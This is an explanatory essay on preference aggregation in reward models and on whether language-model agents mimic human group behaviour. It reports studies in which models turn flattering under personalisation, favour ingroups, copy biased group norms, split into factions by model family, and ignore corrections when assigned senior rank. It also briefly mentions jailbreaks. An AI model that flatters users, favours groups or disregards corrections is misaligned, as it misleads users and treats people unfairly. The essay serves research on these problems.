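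The formula assumes that everybody's choices come from the same scores and that any disagreement is random error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input. In a standard reward model, that includes who the annotator is and whom they compare themselves with. It also includes what other people receive, unless the question or answer mentions it.

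### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about the history of a town. Answer a includes a joke that demeans a local minority, and answer b leaves it out. Sixty annotators find answer a slightly more entertaining, which is worth +1 to each of them. The other forty belong to the minority, and answer a is worth −10 to each of them. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

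Answer a wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to tell the joke, even though answer a's average effect is (60 × 1 − 40 × 10)/100 = −3.4.

More annotators would not help. If the joke harmed each of the forty by only 0.1, its average effect would be +0.56, but the records would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers by their average value to people. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who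 need them.

Real annotators make mistakes, unlike those in the example. If the annotators in the example made mistakes too, but fewer when more was at stake, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the sixty would choose a about 73 percent of the time and the forty almost never would. Answer a would then win only 44 percent of comparisons, and b would rank first. This result depends on all the annotators being equally careful, which can't be confirmed from the records. Even then, b's score would be only 0.25 higher than a's, too small a gap to reflect the harm.

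Developers could instead ask for ratings. If everyone rated b at 50 out of 100, while the sixty rated a at 51 and the forty rated it at 40, a's average would be 46.6, 3.4 below b's. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from 1 to 100 partly because they record how strongly people feel. They acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. A 10-point drop may express mild annoyance for one person and deep humiliation for another.

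Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons rank answers by average value when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, such as when everyone's judgments of every answer contain random errors of similar size. A demeaning joke breaks this condition because people disagree mostly about that one answer, and they do so along group lines.

### An unintended voting rule

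With only two answers, the fitted reward model ranks the majority's choice higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score, conditions that real reward models meet only roughly.

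Suppose the developers add answer c, a clumsier version of b that also leaves out the joke. The sixty rank the answers a, b, c, and the forty rank them b, c, a.

| Share of annotators who prefer | To a | To b | To c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer b now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. If c had instead been a clumsier version of the joke, which the sixty ranked second and the forty ranked last, a would have won by 80 percent to 40 percent. So whether the minority's preferred answer ranks first depends partly on which other answers the developers include.

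*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. In the table, this is option a, and passing over it happens to protect the forty. The paper also notes that ordinary elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give countless answers. The model that writes those answers also changes while developers are still collecting comparisons.

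The Borda count also lets annotators gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretended to prefer c to b, b's average would fall to 40 percent and a would return to first place with 60 percent. An organised group of annotators could use this tactic to promote answers that flatter the group.

Another result from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why strong feelings have so little influence. An answer's Borda count is the average, across annotators, of the share of answers that each annotator ranks below it. The most an annotator can do against an answer is rank it last, which has the same effect whether the answer deeply hurts them or they find it slightly dull. The researchers don't conclude that intensity should always count, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

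### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, every answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the formula becomes:

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the lead into a probability. An answer with a large spread sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones, so estimating the spread requires comparisons with many answers. Comparisons between a and b alone cannot distinguish a small lead with little disagreement from a large lead with much disagreement.

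The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers combined the halves without telling the model which was which. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The drop was a correct sign that the input lacked important information, in this case whether annotators had judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

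Developers can also use the spread to make a system more cautious, by judging an answer on the low end of its range instead of the mean. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. One version of the cautious method reduced this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

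A cautious system might also reject the demeaning joke, since the joke would do very badly at the low end of the range of scores. But the method was tested on two sets of instructions, not on two social groups, and it detects disagreement without identifying who disagrees or why. The system might equally reject an answer that treats the minority as equals if some of the majority bitterly resented that answer.

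### Do group labels help?

If each record also stated the annotator's group, developers could fit one reward model for the sixty and another for the forty. A chatbot could give each person the answer their group prefers, and the developers would see that the forty lose every time answer a wins. They still wouldn't see how much the forty lose, because everyone within a group makes the same choice, and the records look the same whether a person loses 10 or 0.1 from the joke. The records therefore wouldn't help a town choose a single text for all its website's readers. The essay *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a household robot serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent, and can't please all of them all the time.

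Real groups also rarely agree so completely. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much demographic labels help to predict individual judgements. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict each rating, using the same kind of design as a reward model. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), identification number, or both.

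Demographics somewhat improved the model's accuracy in predicting how annotators it had seen in training would rate new texts. Each annotator's identification number improved accuracy much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had not seen in training, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

The two results seem inconsistent, since a real link between, say, age and offence should also help with new people. To explain this, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones. The model had apparently learned to identify individual people by their rare profiles and to predict how each of them rates texts. The researchers also suggest that people with rare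 profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more.

The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski's own study covers four attributes, none of which measures how strongly a person identifies with a group. A model can't infer from the retired nurse's age and education whether she still thinks of herself as a nurse.

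### Why a true average can mislead

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from a fact about their group, even an accurate one. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other find a joke offensive. A system that predicts offence for everyone in the first group and no one in the second will be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without group labels, but it will still misjudge four people in ten.

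Differences within groups are often large. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Most people were near the middle of the two main value dimensions, but every country had substantial numbers in all four quadrants. A system that used only a user's country to choose an answer would often choose the wrong one.

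The same caution applies to rank. Even if accountants did care more about relative pay than nurses do, Ana might be an accountant who hardly thinks about it.

### Communities that people choose

People choose which online communities to join, so membership might be a better guide to their preferences than age, which they don't choose. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) is a test of 12,149 items built from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. In one task, a language model reads a post and a description of a community, then must pick which of about four comments the community liked best.

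The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 percent of the time and the worst 29.6 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, where a system has the least information and an outsider's guess is most likely to be wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In another task, models had to identify which community had produced a given pattern of preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.3 percent, but it kept 92 percent of that accuracy when the researchers hid the pattern and left only the texts, so it was mostly recognising topics and wording. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what a community prefers. The preferences are also estimates, because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, and Lin and Wei had to infer the totals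 from it. Votes also come only from people who happened to read the thread, and comments posted early have more time to collect them.

Lin and Wei then asked whether group identities help to predict individuals' answers, using SocioBench, a separate test based on social surveys. Different identities mattered in different domains. For example, religion strongly predicted opinions about citizenship, and status strongly predicted opinions about the role of government. A profile combining all the identities predicted best in every domain. No single identity was an adequate substitute for the full profile, since predictions from one identity matched those from the full profile less than half the time.

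This is more encouraging than what Orlikowski and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks differ. Religion bears more directly on a person's view of citizenship than on whether an email sounds polite. Lin and Wei report normalised scores for this comparison, so we can tell that the full profile came first but not how many more answers it got right. The variation between domains fits what psychologists say about salience. A model that gave Ana's religion the same weight in every conversation would overestimate its importance in some and underestimate it in others.

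### What the datasets record

To learn how people differ, a model needs data that show which choices came from the same person. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and the Anthropic dataset described above.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Records show who chose | No | Yes | Yes |
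| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per question | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 questions |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

PRISM covers people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. Before the conversations, they described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave, and answered questions about their age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion and country. None of these questions was about whom they compare themselves with. Community Alignment covers fewer countries but has more choices from each person. It is also the only one of the three in which several people judge answers to the same question, which is needed to see directly how a population divides over an answer.

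A dataset can identify its annotators and still miss their preferences if the answers they choose between are too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models the same everyday questions they asked their survey participants. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expressive values that they matched only 41 percent of human preference scores. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a model asked for four answers gave none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. People who wanted such an answer could not choose it, so the dataset could not record their preference.

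Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. Models trained on choices from the more varied sets also learned the intended values much better. They beat the original model in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, compared with close to 50 percent for models trained on choices from the usual sets. Another language model made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data but not how satisfied people would be.

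The same problem would hide a concern for rank. If Ana asks which job to take and all four answers discuss only salary, hours and commuting, her choice among them can't show that she cares what her colleagues earn.

### Does learning about each person pay off?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later to test whether people like models personalised for them. Each of the 530 who returned talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model. The second was the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third was also trained on that participant's own choices. The fourth had no extra training but was given a written profile of the participant.

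| Model | Chosen as best after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's choices and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people. Adapting the model to the individual added 3.3 points, which was of borderline statistical significance. After longer conversations, participants were no more likely to rank the adapted model first than the pooled one, and they rated the adapted model 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

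We can't yet conclude that people are much alike. A typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons. The answers they compared were limited to about 50 words, and Zhang and colleagues found that these answers expressed similar values. The question a person asks also reveals something about them. A student who asks how to pay for college probably wants to hear about grants, so a pooled model can learn to mention them without knowing who is asking. People are also not perfectly predictable. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the best model only 68.8 percent of the time.

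The written profiles may have failed because models that received one gave shorter answers, and participants liked longer ones. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, most of the profiles' disadvantage disappeared. The trained models also became more flattering and more often presented themselves as a friend, and participants favoured both. A personalised model therefore partly learns a preference for length and praise that has little to do with the person's values or groups.

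### Groups, individuals and mixtures

A group-conditioned model takes a group label as input along with the question and answer, so its score is r(question, answer, group). An individual-conditioned model replaces the group label with the individual person. A mixture model represents a population as a few types of people. It learns each type's preferences from the data and estimates how much each person resembles each type.

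Suppose a mixture model has identified two types among the hundred annotators. When one of two answers demeans the minority, the first type chooses it 90 percent of the time and the second type 10 percent. A new annotator has a 40 percent chance of belonging to the second type. If she rejects one demeaning answer, that probability rises to 86 percent, and a second rejection raises it to 98 percent. The model does not need to be given her ethnicity, and it would also assign a member of the majority who dislikes such jokes to the second type.

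| Model | What it needs | What it does with a new person | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Comparisons only | Treats them like everyone else | Overlooks minorities |
| Group-conditioned | A label for each person | Assumes they match their group's average | Misjudges people who differ from their group |
| Individual-conditioned | Many choices by each person | Falls back on the pooled scores | Has too little data on most people |
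| Mixture | A few choices by each person | Learns their type from the first choices | Misjudges people who fit none of the types |

The personalised model in *PRISM-X* is a compromise between the last two. It represents each participant by a set of numbers, made by combining a few shared components with weights fitted to that person's choices. Because the components are shared, the model can use what it learned from one person to serve another. New people get a generic set of numbers. Participants gave methods like this one, which learn from explicit ratings and statements, an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

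### What is still missing about rank

All these models can learn that Ana likes answers that recommend the first job, but none contains the function u(own pay, colleagues' pay) that would explain why. If she moves to a firm where colleagues earn 130, her personal weights stay the same, although she has gone from earning more than her colleagues to earning less. The models don't represent her reference group or what she believes its members earn, and they have no term that makes being behind count more than being ahead.

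A language model could learn some of this from text. If Ana mentions her colleagues' salaries in her question, they become part of the input, and a reward model trained on enough examples might learn to take them into account. Developers could collect those examples by asking annotators the same question several times and changing only what other people earn. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment was designed to do this.

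Annotators also judge each answer as if they alone will receive it. Suppose a hundred job applicants compare two pieces of advice, and all of them honestly prefer the one that will make their application stand out. The reward model will give that advice a very high score. If a chatbot then gives it to all hundred, they will each spend an evening rewriting their applications and nobody will stand out. Group labels or personal profiles would not have corrected the score, because the value of the advice depended on how many other people got it.

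## Do language models predict group behaviour or caricature it?

Language models are trained on text in which people argue about politics, complain about colleagues and support their teams, so they may have learned a lot about group behaviour that preference datasets don't record. Researchers already use them as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. If a researcher asks a model to answer a questionnaire as a hundred nurses and then as a hundred accountants, it might get each profession's average answer right but make the nurses more alike than real nurses are, or the two professions further apart. The model might also favour one profession when it has to divide money between them itself. A model that avoids one of these errors can still make another.

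### Electing a leader

*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compared the group decisions of people and language models. The researchers recruited 748 people online for a survival exercise called Lost at Sea, in groups of four that each included two men. After a discussion by text message, each person rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to lead. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one of them. The leader's score on a survival task determined the group's reward. Everyone also did the task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader.

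In 88 groups, people could see each other's names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, they saw only animal aliases such as "Bear". Men did no better at the task than anyone else, but the groups with visible identities elected a man 65 percent of the time. These groups' leaders scored 14.5 percent below the best member on average, partly because the best member hadn't volunteered and partly because the group chose someone else. Groups with aliases elected a man 55 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half, and passed over the best candidate less often. With so few groups, the drop from 65 to 55 percent could be due to chance.

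The researchers then replaced each person with an agent, a copy of a language model playing that participant. They gave each agent the participant's demographic details and survey answers, along with the real group's discussion, and took it through the same steps. The agents did not hold their own discussions because, in trials, these went in directions that the human discussions never did. The main comparison used small models available in April 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

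When identities were visible, the Gemini agents elected the same person as the human group 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Their choices also fell short of the best leader by about as much as people's did, and for the same reasons. The GPT agents also matched the human choices more often than chance. The Claude agents did not, but their leaders scored only about 2 percent below the best member. Qian and colleagues therefore call Gemini and GPT mirrors of human bias, and they call Claude a mask.

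| Share of groups that elected a man | Identities visible | Aliases |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini | 61% | 58% |
| GPT | 50% | 59% |
| Claude | 57% | 73% |

These figures don't fit the two labels neatly. GPT often picked the same leaders as people, but it elected men exactly half the time, so it did not reproduce the human bias towards men. Ties may also partly explain why Claude's groups elected excellent leaders, since a group is very likely to elect one of its best members when several are equally good. In 93 percent of Claude's groups with visible identities, at least one man and one other member shared the top score, compared with 36 percent of the human groups.

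Hiding identities did not make the models neutral. Gemini and GPT then matched the human choice more often than chance only when people had elected a man, and Claude elected more men than it had when identities were visible. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models associate leadership with men and with confident language, which remained in the transcripts after the names were removed. When the researchers also withheld each agent's own demographic details, agreement with the human groups disappeared.

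### Simulating one person at a time

Agents might predict people better if they had more information about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to an agent. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

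*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) breaks the survey results down by group, and the interviews improved accuracy in every group. Across income brackets, accuracy ranged from 54 to 60 percent with demographic details alone and from 64 to 69 percent with interviews. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst predicted age groups also shrank, from 6.5 to 4.6 points, though the difference between regions grew slightly.

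*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a later test, was much less encouraging. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury consumption. They compared each person's answers with those of a digital twin, an agent given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83.

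| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The first two accuracy figures are statistically indistinguishable. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. The extra answers improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. For a whole population, the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people.

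Park's study reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers across different questions. Nearly everyone thinks children should learn to read and almost nobody thinks theft should be legal, so an agent can score well on that measure by giving the same two answers for everyone. To tell whether Ana cares more about rank than her colleagues do, we need to compare answers between people, and the twins did poorly on that comparison.

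Models can often tell which of two groups will agree more with a statement. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a language-model system got the direction of group differences right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. The system had trained on the same families of surveys it was tested on, so this was a fairly easy test. A model can also get the direction right while badly exaggerating the difference.

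### Flattened groups

If 55 percent of nurses and 45 percent of accountants support a policy, a model that gives everyone their group's most common answer gets the direction right but turns a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. A model can also caricature groups while getting their averages exactly right. Suppose nurses average 5.0 and accountants 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each profession. If answers follow a bell curve, a random nurse scores higher than a random accountant about 59 times in 100. If the model keeps both averages but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, that rises to 76 times in 100, so profession seems to reveal much more about a person than it does.

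There is fairly consistent evidence that simulated people vary too little. *Conditional Endorsement* cites work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson on how models prompted to represent identity groups can misportray and flatten them. Peng and colleagues' twins also varied less than the people they copied. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that twins' answers to questions about trust in health care clustered near the middle of the scale, while real answers were spread out. On two of the questions, the twins expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did. A health service that relied on these twins would underestimate how many patients distrust it.

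The evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups is weaker, and some evidence suggests they understate them. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) gave agents detailed demographic profiles and asked them to judge factual claims. Accuracy varied with ethnicity, politics and education among real people, but hardly at all among the agents. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), a model wrote comments for forums that supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in 2016. Its comments favoured the forum's candidate slightly more than the real ones did, especially in the Trump forum, but the study found no strong or systematic partisan bias.

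These results may differ because the tasks differ. Judging whether a claim is true gives an agent a reason to ignore its assigned identity, while writing as a Trump supporter requires it to express one. Shrinking group differences is therefore not a safe correction for every simulation. A modeller needs real answers from at least some members of each group to check the size of the difference and how much members disagree among themselves.

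### A label when giving is free

Researchers have also asked whether models favour a group when they answer or act as themselves rather than imitate people. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues found social identity biases in many models by prompting them to write sentences about "we" and "they". These sentences show that a model associates "we" with praise, which is unsurprising given what people write, but not what the model would do for its group.

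Later studies adapted for language models the minimal group experiments, in which the Bristol schoolboys shared out points between two arbitrary groups. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, noticed that in every published version she could find, the agent divided points between two others and could keep none. She ran this version and another that differed only in letting the agent keep points for itself. She measured favouritism as the ingroup member's points minus the outgroup member's, so giving 8 and 2 counted as 6.

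When agents could not keep points for themselves, a bare label such as "Blue" or "Gold" had large effects on how they divided the points. Chen reports effects of 6 to 9 points in her summary, but her full results are more varied. Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models showed effects of 3.8 to 9.6 points, with a median of about 6. When agents could keep points, the median for those 12 fell to about 2. Three of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points evenly when they could not keep any and showed almost no effect of the label when they could.

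Part of this effect came from the prompt. The free version told agents that they would "receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of agents who gave everything to one side fell from more than half to a quarter, although they still couldn't keep anything. When agents could keep something for themselves, none gave everything to one side. Chen interprets this to mean that a free choice encourages a model to act out group membership. The earlier studies therefore measured how a model responds to a scene about groups, and we can't infer from them how much an agent would give up for its own side.

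However, the fall from 6 to 2 exaggerates how much the label's influence weakened, because agents who keep points have fewer to divide. In one test, agents kept about four points and the label still gave the ingroup a lead of about 2.6. If they gave away the other six, the ingroup received about 4.3 and the outgroup about 1.7, which is a 72 percent share for the ingroup. When giving did not reduce an agent's own points, a lead of 6 meant 8 points against 2, or 80 percent. By this measure, the label still influenced how agents divided the points they gave away, but they gave away far fewer.

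The Bristol boys couldn't pay themselves either, so the free version is right for comparing models with them, but not for predicting how an agent will spend a budget it could use for something else.

### Copying what the group does

The free version also hid the effect of experience. Chen's agents were placed in small societies, usually of eight, and shared out points for ten rounds before the final test. If agents already give nearly everything to their ingroup because of a label alone, ten rounds of favouritism can add almost nothing. In the costly version, experience added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers who shared their group label but had not taken part in those rounds.

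Chen replaced the real rounds with invented records to find out what the agents had learned. The table shows the level of favouritism in the costly version for three models.

| What the record showed | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone split evenly | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favoured the other group | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |

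All 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group once their own group had done so, which suggests that they copy the behaviour they observe rather than act on a fixed loyalty. GPT-6 Astra had seemed indifferent to groups because it began every real game with an even split and then saw only even splits. Opus copied its group more readily when the group was generous to outsiders than when it favoured its own members.

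Chen also tested how agents divided money when one ingroup member had been stingy to them and one outsider generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, but the four smallest still gave more to the ingroup member. An earlier finding was that agents favour their group even when nobody's label is visible. When Chen hid the labels and also gave both candidates new names, this favouritism almost disappeared on 14 of 15 models, which indicates that the agents had been recognising individuals.

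The agents seemed to differ from people in how they treated group rank. Chen gave three groups unequal wealth and let every agent move to another group for free. Social identity theory predicts that members of a low-status group will try to leave it when they can, but on eight models no agent moved, and on six more at most a tenth did. Most said that members of their own group had supported them. Showing everyone's wealth also reduced favouritism, from 6.7 points to 4.0 on GPT-4.1 mini. No people played this game, so we don't know how many would have moved, but researchers can't assume that such agents will seek higher rank as people do.

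The agents' stated intentions also predicted their behaviour poorly. In one scenario, another group excluded and robbed the agent's group while a neutral third group was available. No GPT-6 Astra agent said it would leave, which would have looked like loyalty in a survey, but when Chen offered them an exit, every agent gave up three of its ten points to take it.

Some of Chen's results depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of experience in several smaller and mid-sized models, while the nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording. Fifteen of the 18 models came from one company.

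### Believing one's own side

Agents also give more weight to answers from their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a classic conformity experiment in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. They showed 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, questions with one correct answer, together with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, alongside results from a 1990 human study.

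| Who gave the wrong answer | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without a group label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The ingroup | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The outgroup | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models shifted in the same direction as people, but much less. When they reasoned step by step before answering, the average remaining differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Meaningless colour labels produced the strongest resistance to the outgroup, with only 4.2 percent adopting its answer. When peers were labelled "AI assistants" or "human participants", the models followed AI peers more than unlabelled ones, but did not follow human peers significantly less. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to people, or that models already assume unlabelled peers are human.

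People resist a wrong majority much better when one other person gives the right answer. In Solomon Asch's original experiments, this reduced conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. But when the majority belonged to the models' ingroup and an outgroup member gave the right answer, the models' adoption of the wrong answer rose to 21.4 percent. So a lone dissenter could increase conformity in a simulated jury where it would reduce it in a real one.

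Since the majority in these tests was always wrong, distrust of the outgroup made the models more accurate. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) included cases where the outsider was right. They gave agents invented life stories and had each agent hear from one peer with a similar story and one with a different story. Agents accepted the same wrong answer more often when it came from the similar peer. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. Removing the life stories brought the bias close to zero.

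Trusting similar people is sometimes reasonable. Someone who shares Ana's tastes can better predict which film she will enjoy, so a system that followed that person's advice would not be showing tribal loyalty. But a similar life story does not make a peer more reliable on the general-knowledge and reasoning questions that Lei and colleagues used.

Labels can also make it harder for a group of agents to agree. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into games they could only win together. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader, and no agent gained anything if the leader came from its own family. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions by family. The average success rate in the cooperative games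 fell from 96 to 81 percent, and the agents generated 55 percent more text to reach a decision.

The factions followed the labels even when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them so that they no longer matched the real models, or replaced the family names with colours. It is too early to call this loyalty, because the leadership game has no right answer and agents trying to agree on a leader have little to go on except the labels. Several families can therefore each settle on one of their own members and then fail to agree with one another.

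### Rank between models

Less research has examined whether agents defer to rank. In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of agents rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and revise their own. When both agents were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the one described as a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the one described as a senior expert and team leader.

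Credentials alone had little effect. In a pilot that mentioned only qualifications and experience, the difference was 6 points and could have been chance. The later version also included instructions about whose judgment should take precedence, so the junior agent may have been following those instructions, which is closer to obeying authority than to granting status.

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and concluded that ability matters more than assigned rank. His figures support this only partly. When the two had equal rank, the weaker model deferred in 78 percent of trials, but the stronger one did so in 76 percent. Two different models may disagree more often at the start than two copies of one model, which gives both more to revise. Assigned rank did matter when the stronger model was senior, as its deference rate fell to 37 percent. In a working system,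 a senior title could make a capable agent ignore a correction it needs. The thesis covers one task and two small, old models, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Simulating bias and acting on it

Whether a model should reproduce human favouritism depends on what the model is for. Suppose Ana's firm wants to forecast whom its departments will elect as team leaders. If voters pass over capable women, an accurate forecast has to include that bias. If the firm instead asks the same system to recommend a leader, the system should compare the candidates' abilities and not prefer a man because the voters would. The group membership term in the earlier utility functions therefore belongs in the forecast but not in the recommendation.

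A fair simulation can mislead people who are trying to reduce bias. Suppose the firm wants to know whether hiding candidates' names would help women. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, human groups appeared to elect fewer men under aliases, though the drop may not have been real, while the share of men elected by the Claude agents rose from 57 to 73 percent. If the firm had tested the idea on those agents, it would have rejected it. The researchers had told the agents to play particular people, so Claude's choices were errors where they were fairer than those people's, though the same choices might have been an improvement as advice on whom to elect.

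The opposite mistake is to let a good simulator make the decision. Because Gemini agrees with the human groups, it is useful for studying how people pass over good leaders, but for the same reason it is a poor choice for a hiring panel. Asking only for "human-like" behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves unclear whether the system should predict the panel's choices or improve on them.

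A model's own choices are therefore weak evidence of what it can predict. GPT-6 Astra's even splits don't show that it would expect the Bristol boys to split evenly. A developer can test prediction by asking the model what a named group of people would choose and checking the answer against real choices. The developer can then test the model's conduct by asking it to make the same choice itself. If group membership is irrelevant to the decision, the model's own choice should stay the same when only the group labels are swapped.

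If a system will see how people around it behave, developers should repeat the test after showing it records of groups favouring themselves. An assistant that helps with promotions, for example, may read years of such records from the firm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra treated groups equally until Chen showed them records of this kind, and then favoured their own group by more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 showed less than 1 point of favouritism after such records, so a model can read about a biased norm without adopting most of it.

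The two uses can also require different instructions. Lei and colleagues tried three ways to reduce their agents' bias, and the most effective was telling them to judge arguments only on their logic and ignore who made them. That makes sense for an agent that checks facts. But if an agent is supposed to predict how a loyal party member will react to the other party's argument, the instruction would remove the bias the researcher wants to study.

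## What happens when a system serves these preferences as it finds them?

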